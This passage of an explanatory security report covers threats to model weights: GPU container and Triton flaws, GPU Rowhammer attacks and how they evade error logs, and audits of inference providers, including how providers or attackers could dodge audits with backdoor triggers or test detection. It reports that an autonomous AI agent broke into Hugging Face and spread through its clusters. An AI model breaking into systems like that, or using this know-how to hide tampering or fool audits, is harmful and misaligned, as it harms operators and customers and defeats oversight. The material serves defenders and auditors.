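NVIDIA disclosed the next flaw in July 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a malicious container could use it to gain root access (full administrative control) on the host. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10 and quotes an NVIDIA advisory that includes "data tampering" among the possible results. Wiz demonstrated the escape on a test system, where a container wrote a file to the host. It inferred that a malicious customer of a shared AI service could steal or manipulate the models of every other customer on the machine. Wiz did not demonstrate this, but the inference is reasonable because root access normally includes permission to change other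 customers' files.

NVIDIA fixed this flaw in version 1.17.8 and published a setting that let operators disable the faulty component if they could not update at once. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the public record of the flaw, listed no known exploitation on 18 July 2025. That was only three days after NVIDIA disclosed the flaw, so the entry does not rule out later exploitation.

Another flaw in the toolkit became public on 1 July 2026. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates it 8.5 out of 10 for severity in its database entry *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, an attacker could exploit the gap between when the toolkit checks something and when it uses it, and might then run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw. Ben-Sasson and Riancho had traced the 2024 flaw to the same type of mistake, which suggests that operators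 should expect more flaws of this kind.

Wiz says containers should never be the only barrier between customers, and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. An attacker who exploited a toolkit flaw would then control their own virtual machine, but would still have to escape it to reach anyone else's weights.

### Taking over a server by sending it requests

Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's open-source software for running models. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes flaws that together could have let an outsider take control of a Triton server just by sending it requests, without an account or a container on the machine. Sending requests does not normally let someone run code on the server, but these requests could have done so by exploiting the server software rather than persuading the model.

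Wiz found that an attacker could read and write the private memory of one Triton component. It outlined ways to get from there to full control but withheld the details. It listed stolen models and manipulated answers among the possible consequences, but did not report demonstrating either. NVIDIA received the report in May 2025 and released the fix, in version 25.07, on 4 August. Anyone who could reach an unpatched server over a network might have been able to use the flaws. A provider that put its own software between the public and Triton may have been less exposed.

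GCVE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025), published in September, records another Triton flaw in the controls for managing models. It could also let an attacker run code remotely and tamper with data. The entry lists no known exploitation.

### The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Researchers found all of these flaws and reported them privately before publishing, but the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was a real attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in its data-processing software and ran code on one of its servers. The intruder then gained control of the server itself, collected credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

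Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and it checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean. At the time of the disclosure, it was still assessing whether the intruder had affected any customer or partner data. Its statement about tampering did not mention private models, which are harder for outsiders to check because they have no copy to compare them with.

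Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run. An attacker with the same access and a different aim might have targeted the models. The intrusion followed an ordinary route, through unsafe handling of an uploaded file and then credentials that opened other systems.

### Control of the host

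An attacker with root access to a host can change a model's weights directly, on disk or in memory, without bit flips. The GPU driver runs on the host and, as Lin and colleagues explain, can reach any part of the GPU's memory. MIG partitions and separate page tables protect customers from each other but not from whoever controls the driver. Confidential computing is meant to address this by using hardware to keep the host out of a customer's memory.

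An attacker with root access can also carry out the model swap that worries Banerjee and Aarne, and can test the replacement elsewhere until it passes for the original. If the operator checks the model's signature on the same host, the attacker may be able to disable the check.

For most cloud customers, ordinary software flaws are probably a greater danger than Rowhammer. Wiz similarly argues that "old-school" weaknesses in infrastructure are the immediate threat to AI systems. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells tools for finding such weaknesses, but its researchers did get into several commercial services this way. An AI agent also got into Hugging Face without a hostile group directing it there. Bit-flip attacks have so far been laboratory demonstrations.

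None of these reports describes anyone altering another customer's weights. Part of the reason must be that security researchers try not to damage other people's property, and finding a working credential is usually enough to prove their point. The lack of reported tampering therefore doesn't show that the weights were safe.

Software flaws are easier to repair than hardware faults. NVIDIA took about two months to fix the 2025 toolkit flaw after Wiz reported it, and less than three to fix the Triton flaws. Installing the update removes the weakness. A memory chip prone to Rowhammer stays that way, although error correction and other defences can make the fault harder to exploit. Hardware faults may therefore matter more to a provider that updates quickly and gives each customer a separate virtual machine, because it has already closed the easier routes.

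An attacker who controls a host can usually steal the model's weights as well as modify them, since anyone who can overwrite a file can nearly always read it. Read access is less likely to allow modification. Some operators keep their checkpoints in central storage that the servers can read but not change, so an attacker who takes over one of those servers can copy the original weights but can alter only the copies on that server.

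## Rowhammer on the memory of GPUs

Rowhammer lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers described the fault in ordinary computer memory in 2014, and in July 2025 a team at the University of Toronto showed that it also affects the memory of GPUs. Four more attacks followed, the latest in August 2026. The Toronto attack could ruin an image classifier on a card with error correction turned off. The latest attack can take over the whole computer even with error correction on, although the researchers have shown this on only one model of card.

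### How repeated access flips a bit

A memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh it regularly. In GDDR6, the controller refreshes every row of cells within 32 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak a little faster. This does no harm in normal use, but a program that opens the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a weak cell nearby until its bit flips.

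Page tables can't stop the attack, because the attacking program opens only rows it is allowed to use, and the damage happens in a row it never addresses. The weak cells differ from chip to chip, so an attacker has to search each card for them.

Memory makers build a defence called Target Row Refresh into their chips. It watches for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. But it can track only a limited number of rows at a time, and all five attacks on GPUs bypassed it.

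### What error correction can repair

ECC stores a few check bits alongside the data. Only some combinations of data and check bits are valid, and in the usual kind of code any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored bits differ from the right combination by one bit and from any other valid combination by at least three, so the hardware can restore the right one. After two flips, the stored bits may be equally close to two valid combinations, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it.

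Three flips can leave the stored bits one bit away from a valid but incorrect combination. The error-correction hardware then handles this as a single-bit error and "corrects" it, which adds a fourth wrong bit. The program continues with bad data, and engineers call this silent data corruption.

NVIDIA does not publish the details of its scheme. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the behaviour of one workstation card that each byte of check bits covers 16 bytes of data, or eight 16-bit weights. On that card, an error in two bits aborts everything running on the GPU, which then needs a reset before further use.

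ECC takes up about 6% of a workstation card's memory and, according to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), can slow AI models by up to 10%. Some operators leave it off. The GPUThor team rented three of its four test cards from a cloud provider that had disabled ECC and gave customers no way to enable it. The team notified the provider without naming it publicly, and says ECC is off by default on several cloud GPUs.

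### GPUHammer: the first flips

The first attack, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), targeted an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. With ECC off, the researchers produced eight bit flips in four of the card's several hundred memory banks. They used such flips to corrupt five image classifiers and cut their accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. In the worst case, they report, a single flip lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

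The attacker had to run their own program on the card but did not need administrator rights. The attacker and victim also had to share the card by time-slicing, so that the victim's model was in its memory during the attack.

Eight flips in four banks works out to about 16 per gigabyte, or one weak bit in every 540 million. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would have around 240 weak bits. That can be enough for sabotage, but an attacker who needs one particular bit for a backdoor has very little choice.

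NVIDIA responded with a security notice in July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its warning that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families covered by that advice, from Volta to Blackwell. NVIDIA added that the researchers had found ECC effective. This was correct at the time, because GPUHammer never produced enough flips close together to defeat ECC.

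AMD gave similar advice for its own GDDR6 cards. AMD's *GPUHammer* explains that ECC would either correct or report the flipped bits. The Toronto experiments used NVIDIA hardware, so they don't show how easily bits flip on AMD's cards.

### From stray flips to page tables

Besides changing individual weights, Rowhammer can corrupt a GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program can reach. Three attacks made public by early April 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, corrupted these tables or the directory that points to them. Each let an ordinary program control its own memory access, and so read and write any part of the GPU's memory, including other programs' data.

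An attacker with this access no longer needs a weak cell underneath the weight they want to change. One suitable bit flip anywhere in the right table is enough, and they can then alter any number of weights with ordinary write commands.

*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, also describes bit flips on a cheaper card, the GeForce RTX 3060, which is common in desktops. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports totals of 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on the RTX A6000.

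All three attacks could spread from the GPU to the rest of the computer. A GPU can read and write the computer's main memory directly, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts which parts of that memory the GPU can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the computer only when the IOMMU was off, which according to Lin, Qu and colleagues is a common default in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

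GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on because it went through NVIDIA's driver, which the IOMMU has to let the GPU communicate with. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the Toronto researchers, explaining that the attack used memory-safety bugs in the driver to gain root access. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* concludes that the IOMMU does not stop the attack, although it is effective against most attempts by a device to reach main memory. NVIDIA can fix the driver bugs, but an attacker could still control the GPU's own memory.

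The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUBreach on 11 November 2025. CyberInsider reports that Google paid the team a bug bounty and that NVIDIA said it might update its notice. Turning on ECC still stopped all three attacks.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Furthest result | Shown with ECC on? | IOMMU setting for host takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | Collapse of image classifiers | No | No takeover shown |
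| GeForge, 2026 | 18 | Control of the host | No | Off |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | 45 | Control of the host | No | On or off |
| GDDRHammer, 2026 | 758 | Control of the host | No | Off |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host | Yes | On or off, depending on the error |

### GPUThor: hundreds of thousands of flips

GPUThor differs from the earlier attacks mainly in how many bits it flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues tested it on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory and ECC turned off. They attacked four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank, and repeated the test with the GPUHammer method for comparison.

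| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | 16-byte chunks with two flips | 16-byte chunks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

Four banks make up between 1% and 2% of each card's memory, so the figures per gigabyte are extrapolations. They are probably not far off, because the worst bank on the A5000 had about a third more flips than the average of the four, a small difference compared with the gap between the two methods. The best published attack on a computer's main memory produced about 550,000 flips per gigabyte, so GPU memory no longer looks much more resistant to Rowhammer than main memory.

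With ECC off, more flips make a takeover much faster. When the team combined its new method with the published GPUBreach code, a takeover on the A6000 took just over a minute, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's flips. Both times include the search for a usable weak cell. On the A5000, the takeover took only seven minutes even with GPUHammer's flips.

Even at the A5000's rate, only about one bit in 23,000 is weak. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would contain about 5.6 million weak bits instead of 240. An attacker who wants to flip a weight directly would have far more bits to choose from, but any particular bit is still very unlikely to be weak.

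The multi-bit errors in the last two columns add up to 387 chunks with two flips and two chunks with three. The paper places them in the experiments with ECC off, as does The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* presents them as results with ECC on. ECC would have failed to correct these errors, but it was off when they occurred.

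The team could turn on ECC only on the A6000, which it owned, so it demonstrated a takeover with ECC on for that card alone. The A5000's higher flip rate suggests that it would be at least as vulnerable. The Next Web also wrongly describes a takeover of all four cards with ECC on.

### Taking over a card with ECC on

In a test on the A6000 with ECC on, four banks tested for about a day each produced 94 detected errors and one silent corruption. The Hacker News reports a one-day test of a single bank that produced 11 detected errors and one silent corruption.

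An attacker could use both types of error to corrupt page tables. Silent corruption was more convenient because the card kept running. After silently corrupting the page tables, the attacker could use the method from GPUBreach to take over the host, even with the IOMMU on.

The team found that an attack can succeed even when the GPU detects the memory error, because the GPU briefly continues to use the corrupted data before it stops. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions that would have worked for the attack. This version of the attack reached the host only with the IOMMU off, because there was too little time for the longer method that exploits the driver. The attacker kept control of the host after the crash.

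Preparation took about four days, and the attack less than two minutes. The attacker again had to run a program on the card but needed no special privileges. The team assumed that no other customer was using the card, so the experiment shows that an ordinary user can become the administrator of a machine, not that one cloud customer can attack another. As with the container escapes at hosting companies, a virtual machine would presumably confine the takeover, but a container would not.

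### How well a flip can hide

With ECC off, the memory doesn't check for errors, so a flipped weight leaves no entry in an error log. An attacker can therefore change the weights directly and covertly, provided the flips don't cause visible damage. Unwanted flips spoiled some of the backdoors that Roy and colleagues tested in main memory, and they are a risk in GPU memory too. The A5000 averaged 0.76 flips per row, so a row with one useful weak bit will quite often have another weak bit.

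ECC makes this much harder. To change a weight directly, an attacker needs three weak bits in the same 16 bytes, which hold eight weights, and must want to flip all three. The faulty correction then flips a fourth bit that the attacker does not choose. An attacker would be extremely unlikely to find three such bits in the right eight weights of a particular model.

An operator would also be very likely to notice the search, because it causes far more crashes than silent errors. On the A6000 there were 94 crashes for one silent error. The multi-bit errors with ECC off were similarly imbalanced, with 387 pairs and two triples. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few silent errors, but pairs are clearly much more common than triples. Each crash aborts every job on the card. Lin, Qu and colleagues estimate that deliberate crashes could keep a cloud machine out of service for about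 five and a half hours a day, assuming each recovery takes 18 minutes.

Crashes also change the card permanently. After each detected error, the card replaces the damaged row with one of the bank's eight spares. The A6000 used up the spares in one bank within 18 hours and raised a flag that marks a card as defective. The team points out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

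A careful attacker can avoid most of the crashes. The four-day preparation included a search for suitable groups of weak bits without triggering them all at once. The card still corrects and counts the single-bit errors along the way, and it counts a silent corruption as a successful correction. An administrator watching the count could notice an attack being prepared, but the counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors, and a single miscorrection looks the same as an error caused by a cosmic ray.

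The page-table route leaves different evidence. The attacker needs a multi-bit error only once, to gain control of the tables, and then alters the weights with ordinary write commands. The card calculates new check bits for every ordinary write, so ECC would detect no error in the altered weights. All the warning signs come before the weights change, and a later investigation would find a suspicious error count but no fault in the memory that holds the model.

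The attacker's choice of error affects how noticeable the attack is. If the corruption is silent, the model keeps running and can go on using its altered weights. If the error is detected, the operator has to reload the model, but by then the attacker may have root access to the host and could change the weights again as they load. The crash would look like an ordinary hardware failure, which operators of large GPU clusters see from time to time.

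ECC is therefore a better defence against direct changes to weights than against an attacker who takes over the machine first. With ECC off, either route may leave no record in the card's error log, and the page-table route is quicker and more precise. A capable attacker would probably flip weights one at a time only if the page tables were out of reach.

### Cards that showed no flips

Lin, Qu and colleagues tried GPUThor on a one-gigabyte region of memory on each of several other cards and found no bit flips. The cards were the RTX 3080 Mobile, the A10, workstation cards of the newer Ada generation, the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090 and the A30. Most use GDDR6, but the RTX 4090 uses GDDR6X, a faster variant, and the A30 uses HBM2, an early version of the memory found in data-centre accelerators.

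The A10 is an exception, even though it has the same processor generation and memory type as the four vulnerable cards, so neither can be the whole explanation. The team suspects that its refresh defence differs or that its memory is not vulnerable. The manufacturer of the memory chips may also matter. The A6000's chips came from Samsung, but the team could not identify the maker of the chips on the cloud cards.

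Finding no bit flips on a card is weaker evidence than finding some, because a better attack could still find flips on a card that now appears safe. GPUHammer's method produced 22 flips on the same A6000 where GPUThor produced more than 57,000, so the first result badly understated the card's vulnerability.

Most of the largest AI models run on HBM, and there is no public demonstration of Rowhammer changing a model's weights in that memory on a GPU. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA said in its August 2026 guidance that tests on GDDR6X and HBM2e (a later version of HBM2) produced no flips. But HBM is made of the same leaking cells as other memory. In 2023 work on Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, cited in the GPUThor paper, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues found a refresh defence resembling the one in GDDR6.

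The A100, an Ampere accelerator for data centres, also uses HBM. Lin, Qu and colleagues did not test it, but they discuss how it would respond to multi-bit errors. The A100 can confine a detected error to the program it affects, so the other jobs on the card keep running. This limits the damage from deliberate crashes, but may also make them less noticeable. Its ECC has the same basic limit as the A6000's, and the researchers expect that three flips in certain positions would get past it. Nobody has shown that an attacker can produce those flips on an A100.

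Newer memory types, HBM3 and GDDR7, have additional error correction inside the chips. This hides single errors from the rest of the system, which makes an attacker's search harder. GPUThor does not consider it a complete defence, because other researchers have already defeated similar protection in DDR5, the current main memory of servers and desktops. The paper prefers stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often programs open each row. Both have to be built into the hardware, so they will mostly help buyers of future cards.

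### NVIDIA's second notice and the exploit code

The Toronto team reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. NVIDIA asked the team to keep the work secret until late August and published a new notice that month. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarised the advice for its members.

NVIDIA no longer treats ECC as sufficient. It recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share a GPU. It recommends data-centre products for operators who need more assurance. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. The notice has no CVE number, which security teams normally use to track a flaw, so operators who rely on automated CVE lists may miss it.

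NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That holds for detected errors, but Lin, Qu and colleagues used silent corruption to take over the host with the IOMMU on. They found only one silent error in four banks, so the IOMMU still removes most of an attacker's opportunities. It does not protect the weights in GPU memory, which the attacker can reach before touching the host.

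OSG told its members to list their GPUs and give priority to shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines where users can run any program they like. Its own pool had included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, both with GDDR6. NVIDIA does not list either as vulnerable. GPUThor failed on the A10, but the paper reports no test of the RTX 2080 Ti.

The Next Web reported that the GPUThor exploit code would become public on 15 November 2026. The team promised the code in its paper without giving a date, and it is unclear whether they released it on schedule. Operators would be unwise to rely on a delay, because the code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach was already public and the paper describes the new method in detail.

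There is no public record of anyone using Rowhammer on a GPU outside a laboratory. TechSpot said in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the flaw, and reports on the later attacks describe only researchers' tests. The lack of known attacks is some reassurance for operators who keep ECC on, because a clumsy attacker would have crashed their cards repeatedly. It means less for operators who turned ECC off, since their cards would not have logged the flips.

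## Inference providers that serve a changed model

An inference provider can change a model without Rowhammer or a container escape, because it already controls the weights, the software that runs them and the text returned to the customer. The customer requests a model by name and receives an answer, but nothing in that exchange proves which model produced it. An intruder who takes over the provider's servers has the same control.

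Customers may reach a provider through other companies. A gateway sells access to many companies' models through one account. Unofficial resellers offer well-known models at a discount, or in countries where the developer does not sell them. Any of these companies can change the prompt, send it to a different model or alter the answer.

### What a provider might change

A provider can save money by quantising a model without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited nine companies in mid-2024 and found that only two disclosed any optimisation that could affect the answers.

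A provider can save more by answering with a cheaper model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a Llama model that has 405 billion weights with one that has 70 billion. The motive may be fairly innocent, such as moving requests away from an overloaded model, but the customer still doesn't get the model they paid for.

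A provider could also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) suggest in *TOPLOC* that a provider might do this to favour its own commercial interests. Changing the prompt leaves the weights intact, but it can bias the model's answers as consistently as altering the weights would.

An attacker would alter the weights to subvert the model rather than to save money. Ong and colleagues mention that a provider could fine-tune a model to introduce biases, but the auditors whose work is described below reported no weights altered for an attacker's benefit. They were looking for cheaper models and undisclosed shortcuts, and most of their methods would miss a carefully made backdoor.

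### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

In the most direct audit, the auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the responses. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the trusted copy is usually the developer's own service, so the audit cannot reveal tampering at the developer.

A single pair of answers proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random. Gao and colleagues therefore compare many answers at once. They measure how similar the trusted answers are to each other, how similar the provider's answers are to each other, and how similar the two sets are. The distance between the sets is

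(average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the provider's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If both sides run the same model, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.

Suppose an auditor asks each side five times for a random number between 1 and 100. The trusted copy answers 42 four times and 37 once. The provider answers 57 four times and 42 once. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The five trusted answers form ten pairs, of which six match, so their average similarity is 0.6. The provider's answers also average 0.6. There are 25 pairs with one answer from each side, and four of them match, an average of 0.16. The distance is

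0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.88

To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools all ten answers and splits them into two groups of five in every possible way. Of the 252 splits, 12 (4.8%) give a distance of 0.88 or more. The auditor would flag this provider if they accept a 5% risk of accusing an honest one, but would have to collect more answers if they accept only a 1% risk.

The real test compares two longer answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the places where they agree. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues detected quantised or watermarked models 77% of the time in the median case, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia.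 Even after one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. It could therefore expose an attacker who retrains a model carelessly, even when the test prompts are unrelated to the retraining.

Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company. They accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded Together.ai.

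Cai and colleagues were less successful with the same method. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time. It worked better on a larger model, unless the provider mixed in answers from the original. When only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. They also trained classifiers to recognise quantised models from the text they produced, but these were right about half the time, the same as guessing.

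### Fingerprints and surprising answers

An auditor can also look for patterns in a model's answers that distinguish it from other models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used questions with one-word answers, such as a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip, in four languages. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

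Bruckner collected such answers from 165 models for about $34 in total. To measure reliability, he checked how often he could match two halves of one model's answers and tell them apart from another model's. At the setting where false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. With about 120 questions instead of the full set, both rose to 10.6%.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, also ask for random numbers and strings. Their test, IRIS, is designed to catch a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time. They simulated this by mixing real answers from 17 commercial models. When 30% of the answers came from the substitute, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average with 80 queries, and the false alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairings, in which the models were too similar or the claimed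 model was not distinctive enough.

An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can instead measure how likely that model is to write each answer. In *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the auditor runs the model over the returned text and records how surprising each token (a word or part of a word) is. They add up the surprise, subtract the amount expected from the model's own writing, and divide by the usual variation. A score above 3 marks an answer as atypical.

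The genuine model also produces a few atypical answers, especially if the provider uses unusual settings. Mei and colleagues first adjust for the temperature, which controls how random the output is. They then set a limit on atypical answers by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven out of 200.

When a provider substituted 10% of its answers, this method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. However, on long answers, the method flagged one version of the model's previous release at most 7% of the time, even when that version wrote a quarter of the answers. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

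Some providers return log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence available without special hardware, because even quantisation changes them. But several providers do not supply them, and others could stop doing so.

### What audits of real services found

Tests of unofficial resellers have produced the most worrying results. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and audited three of them in late 2025 using LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways with questions on mathematics, science, geography and news. The researchers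 trained classifiers on features such as whether the answer was right, how many steps the model took and how it formatted those steps.

| Audit | Services tested | Result | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies | 11 differed from Meta's weights | False alarms set at 1% |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 matched a different model | 3% false alarms, 5% misses on known models |
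| Lin, Wan and colleagues | GPT-5 at nine gateways | 13% to 97% of answers recognised as GPT-5 | 97% recognised on the official service |
| Bruckner | 34 pairs of providers serving the same model | 10 pairs clearly differed | 7.3% false alarms, 7.3% misses |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 15 pairs of providers serving one open model | 14 pairs differed | 1.7% false alarms in a separate mixing test |

Some resellers' results do look like fraud. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of those resellers charged the official price for GPT-5. A third reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled a small Qwen model.

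But not all 11 failures look like cheaper substitutes. In four of them, the fingerprint matched a newer or more capable model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a provider trying to cut costs has no obvious reason to serve. The endpoints that LLMmap matched to GLM-4-9B also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, a surprisingly small gap for a model of that size. LLMmap may have correctly detected a change but misidentified the replacement. Its error rates come from a trial with only three honest and three dishonest set-ups, so they may not hold for every model in the audit.

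A service can also match the real model's fingerprint and still perform poorly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but reduced the time it could spend reasoning. That would affect patients as badly as using a worse model, even though the weights were unchanged.

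The classifier recognised at least 89% of the answers from each of five gateways that offered GPT-5, but only 13% to 71% from each of the other four. Lin, Wan and colleagues think the low figures suggest that some gateways may be sending requests to other models, but they could not see inside any of the gateways. They also found that one gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices implied, a finding that does not depend on statistical inference.

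Bruckner found that answers from Palmyra X5, which the software company Writer sells as its own model, were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and not an accusation. The same method placed an NVIDIA model built on Llama closer to Qwen than to Llama, so a fingerprint is an unreliable guide to a model's origin.

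### Honest providers also differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPUs do not always add in the same order. The result can also depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, the software version and the other requests being processed at the time. A tiny difference can change one token, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

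Cai and colleagues tried to remove the randomness by having two models always choose the most likely token. They sent 100 questions to various providers and to their own copies of the models, and the answers never matched exactly. A customer who compares a provider's output word by word with the output of their own copy would therefore find apparent tampering almost everywhere.

Providers also choose different settings, often without documenting them. They may change the temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt. Mei and colleagues found that one model's developer applied a penalty for repetition on its own service. When they left penalties out of their list of honest configurations, their audit wrongly flagged the developer's endpoint 27% of the time. When they included penalties, the audit flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most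 7% of the time.

One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the same audit flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. But when the answers were short, the audit passed endpoints that stored weights in only 4 bits. An outside audit can therefore be more likely to flag a system prompt than a change to every weight.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences between their 14 pairs to quantisation and low-level arithmetic routines. Bruckner's ten pairs may have equally ordinary causes, including updated weights. An audit can show that two services behave differently, but not why or, if a model was changed, who changed it. Finding the cause requires access to the servers.

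### Rare triggers and recognised tests

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by doing it less often. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give a rule for how many queries an auditor then needs. Let ε be the share of answers that come from the substitute, q the chance that one of them looks unusual enough to give it away, and δ the chance of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. If the genuine model almost never produces such an unusual answer, the auditor needs about

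ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

queries. For a substitute that writes 10% of the answers and gives itself away half the time, an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of missing it needs 3.0 / (0.1 × 0.5), or 60 queries. If the substitute writes only 1% of the answers, the number rises to 600. When the two models are hard to tell apart, the cost rises faster, with the square of 1/ε, so a tenfold drop in the rate of substitution requires a hundred times as many queries.

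A backdoor is far harder for an auditor to detect, because the altered model behaves differently only when the trigger appears. If one audit query in a million happened to contain the trigger, and the answer always revealed the change, the auditor would need about three million queries by the same rule. If the trigger is a phrase that no auditor would think of, no realistic number of queries is enough. The comparison with a trusted copy, the fingerprints and the surprise score all fail here because they examine ordinary answers, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged.

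Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuned models, but this offers only limited reassurance about deliberate tampering. They didn't try to hide the effect of their fine-tuning, whereas an attacker could keep adjusting the altered model until it passed a published audit. An attacker may also change very few weights, as in OneFlip, which changed a single bit in an image classifier.

A provider can also evade tests by detecting them. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares each prompt with known benchmark questions, sends matches to the genuine model and sends all other prompts to a cheaper substitute. The provider can send questions such as "What model are you?" to the genuine model too, or instruct the substitute to give the expected name.

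Auditors can respond by making their tests look ordinary. Mei and colleagues use prompts from real conversations, as well as code and mathematics. Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for each audit and mixing them with normal traffic, but has not tested whether fingerprints survive rewording. Training can defeat fingerprints more directly. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, a study in which a weaker model, after fine-tuning, passed fingerprint audits as a stronger one.

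An attacker inside a provider could send only one customer's requests to the altered model, which would make little commercial sense for a provider trying to save money. An auditor with a separate account would then see only the genuine model, however good the test. The targeted customer would have to run the audit from their own account, and the test would still need to include the trigger.

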